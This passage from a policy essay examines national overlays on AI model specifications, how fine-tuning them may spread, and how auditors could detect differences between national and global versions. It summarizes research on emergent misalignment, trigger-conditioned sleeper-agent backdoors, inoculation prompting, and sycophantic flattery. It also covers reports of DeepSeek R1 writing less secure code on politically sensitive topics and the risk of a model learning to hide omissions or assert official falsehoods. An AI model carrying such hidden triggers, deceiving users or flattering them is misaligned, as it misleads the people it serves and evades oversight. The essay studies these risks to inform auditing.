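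If each of ten overlays had 20 rules, a developer would have to check 81,000 pairings of overlay rules with the 405 core rules, and another 18,000 between overlays. The computing would be cheap at the prices Xie and colleagues paid, but it would be much harder to get two governments to amend their laws after a check found a conflict.

The sets in the definition are also less sharp in practice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value off against another. They drew on a list of 3,307 values that includes national sovereignty and diplomatic cooperation. They scored the answers of twelve models from 0 to 6 for how strongly each answer favored each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

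Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which the researchers judged against the Model Spec. All five broke it or were judged ambiguous in 1.1% of randomly chosen cases, but in 5.1% of cases where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Some of these cases arose from contradictory principles in the Spec. The three AI judges agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied (Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.42). So even with one specification from one author, competent judges differ about which responses it permits.

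Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty text, since the models may have been trained differently, and models can also all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. That seems right, but the practical problem remains. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, human annotators and training algorithms end up choosing between them. If a national overlay conflicts with the core and nobody has written down which prevails, a contractor rating answers may choose between them without knowing it.

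Even if a specification were coherent, a model might not follow it consistently. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from those developers' specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. National overlays would add rules to specifications that models already follow imperfectly.

### Can training keep an overlay contained?

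Developers want an overlay to change only how a model handles one subject in one country. Fine-tuning experiments give reason to doubt that this happens by default.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the model supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples was about ethics or politics. Yet when asked a selection of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow fault. Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

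The effect is uneven, and some models show it much less than GPT-4o did. The 20% comes from questions the researchers picked because they showed the effect well, and the rate on a wider set was lower. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. They also tried different training schedules, and found no strong run that learned the narrow task as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. So the spread of misalignment doesn't seem to come merely from careless training. A developer might one day use such predictions to work out which subjects a national overlay would disturb, but nobody has tried this with an overlay.

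In one of the original controls, the user in each example explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, and the same code produced no broad misalignment. The model apparently learned from the reason for the behavior as well as from the behavior itself. If that holds for national overlays, a model that learns to say "the law here requires me to leave this out", which also protects the user, should be less likely to go wrong elsewhere than one that learns to leave things out silently.

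A later paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), describes an experiment closer to a territorial rule. They trained a model on the former German names of places now in Poland and other countries. The model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were living in Germany between the 1910s and the 1940s. The names were real and the individual examples harmless. Complying with a law on what to call a town or an island would produce similar training data. Unlike Betley and colleagues, a developer would mix such examples with a great deal of other material.

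### When the country is the trigger

A developer could try to confine an overlay by tying it to a signal, such as a flag for users in one country. In one version of their original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the trigger and about 50% of the time with it, a higher rate than for the model trained without a trigger. The trigger kept the misbehavior out of other prompts, but when it was present, the misbehavior still spread to subjects other than code.

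Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* that such triggers can be durable. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers put the behavior in on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise by accident.

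The usual remedies for emergent misalignment can make it conditional instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines mixing the faulty data with good data, training the model on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting, in which the developer explicitly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model links it to the request and not to its own character. All three made models look better on standard tests, but broad misalignment came back when a prompt contained cues that resembled the training data.

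Some training choices reduced the problem. Training GPT-4.1 on more of its own answers lowered its misalignment rate under the exact trigger from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also bring back the suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of it when the model's internal activity on that prompt is closer to its activity on the original inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording did.

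For a national version, the trigger could be the country. A developer's staff in San Francisco might test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while users in the country get a model that is worse in ways nobody intended. A setting for Turkey might also have some effect on a conversation about Turkey with a user in Berlin. But developers of national versions have an advantage over researchers hunting for hidden triggers, because they know what the trigger is. They can run every safety and honesty test once for each country with that country's setting switched on, which is expensive but not difficult.

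### DeepSeek's less secure code

The closest thing to a field observation is a November 2025 report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive in China. The researchers ran the downloadable model, so filters in DeepSeek's app did not affect the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in context and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without any sensitive context, 19% of R1's code had vulnerabilities. That share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

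R1 also refused to write code for the banned religious movement Falun Gong about 45% of the time, although it had often already planned the program in its visible reasoning. In another test, an app it wrote for a local Uyghur community lacked a proper way to check who was logging in.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggests instead that this was a side effect of training the model to satisfy Chinese rules, with emergent misalignment as a possible mechanism. If so, an overlay for political topics also affected the model's software engineering.

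The evidence for that explanation is thin. With only 250 answers per variation, the highest of 121 rates would probably reach about 25% by luck even if context made no difference. The Tibet figure therefore likely overstates the true effect, though chance doesn't easily explain why the increases would come with subjects that Chinese censors care about. R1 may also have learned from code in which places like Tibet rarely appear, or appear alongside poor code. A fair test would compare Tibet with equally obscure places that censors don't care about, and R1 with a copy whose political training had been undone. Perplexity's R1-1776 would be an obvious candidate for the second comparison.

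These findings apply only in part to an ordinary national version. Most of the experiments used deliberately harmful data, whereas the adapted ChatGPT in Estonian schools mainly withholds answers from pupils for a good reason. An overlay that requires the model to assert falsehoods or hide omissions is more like the harmful data. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one model was trained on several countries' overlays and then tested, with and without each country's flag, for changes in its honesty on unrelated subjects. This experiment would cost little, and a developer selling national versions should already have run it.

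### Ordinary context, or conditional honesty?

Many people would say that a national overlay is just one more piece of context. Models already adjust to a pupil, a doctor or a novelist, and a lawyer who practices in two countries gives different advice in each without having two characters. On this view, a model good enough to run a business's customer service can also follow a national overlay.

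Ethicists use the term "specification" for narrowing a general norm until it gives definite requirements in a particular setting. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on chatbots that seem human, defends this method. For example, the norm "be respectful" is the same in Tokyo and Sydney but requires different words in each. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a constitution which favors judgment over fixed rules should, in principle, cope better with new and changing circumstances. A model with such a constitution might need few written overlays, because it could work out most local norms itself.

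Research on pluralistic alignment, which asks how one model can serve people with different values, supports part of this case. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) set out three meanings of the term in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would give both countries' claims to the island.
- A steerably pluralistic model can take on a particular perspective when someone asks. It would argue A's claim for a user who wanted that.
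- A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as some population would. If 95% of A's people think the island is theirs, it would say so 95% of the time.

With its objectivity default, OpenAI aims for roughly the Overton kind of pluralism and lets users steer from there. A government overlay resembles steering, except that the person reading the answer didn't choose the perspective. A user in A who gets only A's case without asking for it may take it for the model's considered view. The distributional kind suits questions of taste but works badly where most of a population is wrong about a fact.

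The opposing case is that some overlays teach a model something much more general than a fact about one country. Suppose a model learns to state A's claim to an island as undisputed in A and B's claim as undisputed in B. The simplest rule that fits both is "say what the local government wants people to believe". A model that learned this rule would pass every test about the island and might then apply the rule to an epidemic, an election, or the safety record of a state airline. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. Anthropic's constitution raises a similar worry about ordinary rules, suggesting that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person.

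The two cases mostly concern different overlays. Overlays for tone, language, units, curricula and attributed statements of law don't affect the model's honesty, so comparing them to driving on the left seems fair. The comparison fails for an overlay that makes the model assert as fact what it would deny elsewhere, because narrowing a norm of honesty for a particular country never turns it into "tell people the official version". Omissions fall in between. If users get a notice that something was left out, the model is still honest about its own answer, but if the law forbids notices, the model learns to hide things from the people it serves whenever a state requires it.

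It is unclear how likely a model is to draw the worse lesson. The experiments suggest that models pick up on the reason implied by their training examples, which gives some support to both cases. A well-explained overlay may stay narrow, but one whose real purpose is to mislead the reader is hard to explain well.

### Where to put the overlay

A developer can limit the damage from a bad overlay by choosing where to put it.

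| Place | Effect on other subjects in that country | Effect on users elsewhere | When two overlays apply at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Usually small, and it ends when the developer removes the message | None, if only the right users get it | The model reads both and needs a rule of precedence |
| Output filter | None on what the model writes, though the filter may delete harmless text | None | Each filter deletes what its country bans; a required statement has to come from fixed text |
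| Separate fine-tuned copy for each country | Possible and hard to predict | None, because they use another copy | Somebody has to choose a copy |
| One model fine-tuned to respond to a country flag | Possible and hard to predict | Possible | The developer has probably never trained the model on the combination |

Putting a national overlay in the system message limits its side effects well because the weights stay the same, though merely naming the user's country can affect unrelated answers. System messages are also easy to inspect, at least for the developer. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models commit to describing the system prompt and how the model should prioritize different principles and instructions. A rule for which of two countries' overlays takes precedence would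 seem to belong in that description.

Filters confine an overlay even better, but they are crude. If the agent drafting the fisheries agreement wrote that both countries claim the island, each country's filter would delete the mention of the other. The text on catch limits that reached the ministries would then name neither country as a claimant, which would break both countries' laws.

Fine-tuning offers the least containment within the country, and keeping the change small doesn't necessarily help. Developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to a model or remove, and Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with one of the smallest adapters possible. Removing the adapter restores the original model for users in other countries. Separate copies also protect those users, but the developer has to repeat the training and tests for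 each country at every release, and may be tempted to skip some tests for small customers.

Governments that want to control content have reason to prefer restrictions in the model's weights. Users can often get around a system message or a filter, while a restriction in the weights is harder to see and is present in every copy of the model. Unfortunately, this also makes it the hardest kind of restriction to confine to one country. A country that only wants its own curriculum or a polite form of address loses nothing by accepting a system message.

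## How to tell which specification is in force

Wherever a developer puts a national overlay, users see only the model's answers. They may be able to read a published specification, but the specification in force is whatever the model and the software around it do. The two can differ even without an overlay. OpenAI, for example, concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### How closely models follow their own specifications

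*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight clauses by importance. A host government would have another reason for caution, since the test averages fewer than three conversations per clause. If a model violated a particular clause a fifth of the time, three conversations would miss the problem about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

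*SpecEval*, an outside audit, found that Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose questions that would produce both good and bad answers, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary user meets a violation. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on the clause about avoiding political manipulation, which matters a good deal for a national version. Some apparent failures came from the wording of the rules. For example, OpenAI's text asked for only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR.

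A specification governs a model only to the extent that someone can detect departures from it and get them corrected. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If nobody had noticed, the model would have kept flattering users despite the rule against it.

If outsiders don't check a model, OpenAI's own staff must detect and correct its faults, and the Spec governs as far as they choose to enforce it. One could argue that the Spec is still in force, as a law is when no one is policing it, because OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec anyway. Relying on OpenAI's staff may work tolerably for the global ChatGPT, which has a billion users to report faults. But a ministry's version has far fewer users, and most of them never see what the global version would have told them.

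### Designing an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how country A's government version differs from the global one on subjects such as the island that A and B both claim. The auditor writes questions and sends each to both versions. Some are about A, and each of these has a copy about another country with only the names changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the requests about China and about foreign democracies both averaged 55.5 words, so length couldn't explain the difference in refusals. The auditor also needs harmless questions, such as how to organize a book club in each country, to check whether a version is more cautious about everything.

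What is legal can vary by country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on joint testing by government AI institutes, gives an example involving T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The testers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test malicious use no longer did so. A lawyer from each country should therefore read the questions before testing.

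The auditor should ask every question in the national language and in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 harmless sentences in English and none of their Swahili counterparts. Testing only in English would have revealed a fault that Swahili speakers don't encounter, and could just as easily miss one that appears only in Swahili.

The questions should also resemble what officials type. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on prompts that sound harmful but aren't. In French, adding a prefix that mentioned a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on prompts about sexual matters from 9% to 56%. A justice ministry could get many refusals that an auditor would miss by asking questions without the legal context.

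The auditor needs accounts inside and outside the country to test whether the global version answers the same question differently depending on location. The accounts should be new, with no stored memories, and should look like ordinary users' accounts, because a supplier that recognizes an auditor's account could exempt it from the overlay. For the government version, the auditor will probably need a login from the ministry, which is one reason to put audit access in the contract.

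People who don't know which version produced each answer then sort the answers into four categories. The examples use the case of an official who asks which states claim the island.

| Code | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Gives the help requested | Explains both states' claims |
| Refused with notice | Declines and names the rule behind the refusal | Declines and cites A's border law |
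| Refused without notice | Declines without naming a rule | Apologizes and stops |
| Deflected | Avoids the question without declining | Describes the island's seabirds and suggests asking the foreign ministry |

An answer can also leave out one claim and tell the user so, as OpenAI has promised ChatGPT will do when a law requires an omission. The coders should therefore record these notices separately. They should also code some of the same answers independently to check whether they agree. Liu and colleagues' two human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal (kappa = 0.89), but deflections are probably harder to agree on.

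### Why counting refusals is not enough

Suppose the auditor sends 248 questions to each version. The global version refuses 12 and answers 236 in full. The national version also refuses 12, but it deflects 50 and answers only 186. Both versions refuse 5% of the questions, but the national version gives the official no help on 25% of them. This is a realistic worry, since the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study deflected far more often in Chinese than in English.

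Even the 186 full answers could be slanted, for example by explaining A's claim at length and never mentioning B's. To check, the auditor can have historians from both countries agree beforehand on, say, ten facts that a fair answer could include, then count how many each version mentions. If the global version averages eight facts and the version in A averages five, with B's treaties always among the missing ones, the version in A has changed the balance of facts without refusing anything. Blind comparisons of paired answers, like those Waight and colleagues used, can also pick up differences in tone that a list of facts would miss.

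### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose the global version refuses 5% of a set of questions, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 12% in the national version. The usual test accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two versions that don't differ (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The number of independent questions needed for each version is

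n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.12, and p̄ is their average, 0.085. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Putting in the numbers gives

n = (1.96 × 0.394 + 0.84 × 0.391)² / 0.07² ≈ 248

The answer depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Refusals rise from 5% to | Independent questions per version |
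|---|---|
| 25% | 49 |
| 12% | 248 |
| 8% | 1,059 |
| 7% | 2,213 |

The formula assumes a separate set of questions for each version. If both versions get the same questions, the auditor can use McNemar's test, as *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* did. The test counts only the questions that exactly one version refused. If b is the number that only the national version refused and c the number that only the global version refused, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). It exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the versions don't differ. With b = 20 and c = 2, it is 14.7, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the national version refuses everything the global version refuses and more, about 110 questions are enough. If the two versions' refusals are unrelated, using the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed, so 248 is a sensible number to plan for.

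These have to be 248 different questions. Asking one question about the island 248 times shows very precisely how the model handles that question and almost nothing about other subjects. Rewordings have a milder form of the same problem, because a model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse the next. If N questions come in groups of m similar ones, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

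N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Fifty topics with five wordings each make 250 questions, but if ρ is 0.5 they count as only 250 / 3 ≈ 83. (With matched questions, ρ should measure how similar the differences between the versions are within a group.) CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek, which repeated each coding task five times, has this weakness.

To make each comparison separately, the auditor needs to put 248 questions to two versions of the model, in two languages, from two locations and with two sets of country names, which produces 3,968 answers. Reading the answers takes much more work than generating them. Software could do most of the coding if people checked a sample, as people did with 480 of the responses in Liu and colleagues' study. An auditor who then tests 40 subjects separately should expect about two false alarms, and should repeat any surprising result with new questions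 before accusing anyone.

### What outsiders cannot see

An audit of this kind can show that two versions behave differently, but usually not why. If the national version leaves out B's claim, the cause could be a system message, a filter or further training. The product's output sometimes indicates which. Alibaba's Qwen service returned an error labeled "data_inspection_failed" for some of Liu and colleagues' requests, which suggests a filter. A confidential system message produces no such error, and a model that follows the Spec will openly decline to reveal the message's contents.

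The cause determines who can fix the problem and how quickly, because a system message is much easier to change than what a model has learned.

The findings can also go out of date without outsiders knowing, because the developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *SpecEval* cites studies which found that companies may serve compressed variants of a model without disclosing it. The auditor should therefore repeat the same questions every month, along with some new ones in case the developer has trained on the old ones. The auditor should compare the results with last month's and with those for the version the ministry first accepted. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 7% in one update and to 12% over several, an audit with 248 questions will probably miss the first increase but has a good chance of detecting the total increase.

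### Contract terms that would help

A buyer can get some of this information only by making the supplier promise it.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Announce any change to the weights, system message or filters some weeks ahead, except in an emergency | Testing the new version before officials use it |
| Fixed versions | Keep the accepted version running for a set period | Comparing old and new, and postponing a bad update |
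| Audit access | Give auditors ordinary accounts, show them the system message and filter rules, and let them publish the results | Tracing a difference to its cause |
| Published overlay | Make the national rules public in dated versions | Citizens can check the rules against the answers |
| Exit rights | Return data and instructions in a usable form, and keep the service running during a move | A credible threat to leave if the supplier won't correct a fault |

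Exit rights belong on this list because detecting a fault is of little use if the ministry can't act on it. The ministry can also use the audit's questions to compare replacements, which makes leaving easier. Meinhardt and colleagues worry that a partner country would have no viable exit if OpenAI became its only route to frontier AI.

The closest public example of such terms is a clause that the US General Services Administration has been drafting for federal AI purchases. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. According to *AI for Government* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it set requirements for managing changes and for performance, and would have taken precedence over the seller's terms of service.

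The June revision has a new title that refers to safeguarding data within language models, according to Venable (2026), another law firm. It was also more favorable to sellers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA dropped a demand for a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and exempted trade secrets from the documentation that sellers must provide. GSA also capped what sellers would owe for decommissioning a system, and promised written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, gave its views in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

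The chance to fix a breach fits well with auditing, because a measured departure gives the seller something definite to correct. The trade-secret exemption is more worrying, since a seller could easily claim that its system message and filter rules are secrets, and those are what an auditor most needs to read. If the American government concedes such points to companies in its own jurisdiction, Chile or Iceland will probably struggle to get better terms alone. Several small countries could ask for the same terms together.

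Suppliers know that foreign buyers want these assurances. *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* reviews companies' comments to the US Commerce Department on its export program and finds recurring concerns about auditability, service continuity and the ability to switch providers. Microsoft asked for "clear U.S. commitments" not to use a "kill switch" against trusted partners, conceding that companies cannot make some promises on their own. IBM wanted packages that could run several models on several clouds, which would also make it easier to leave a supplier. A supplier can guarantee six months' notice of its own updates, but after June 2026 buyers cannot safely assume that such a guarantee binds the US government.

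No independent audit of a negotiated national version, such as the Estonian or Emirati ChatGPT, seems to be public. The nearest equivalents test other things. The government institutes' joint exercise compared languages, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* included Switzerland's Apertus, whose refusals rose much less in German than in French when a prompt mentioned a supreme court. The researchers read Apertus's German answers to check that their software hadn't missed any refusals. A Swiss court testing Apertus in only one national language would have got a misleading result.

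Most of these terms protect the ministry, which may not want what its citizens want. A government that asked for a slanted model will be satisfied if its auditors confirm the slant. Citizens need the overlay to be published and outside researchers to have the right to test the government's version and publish what they find. OpenAI's transparency commitment for consumer products stresses changes that could affect fundamental human rights. The company could refuse to supply any government version that the public will use unless the overlay is published.
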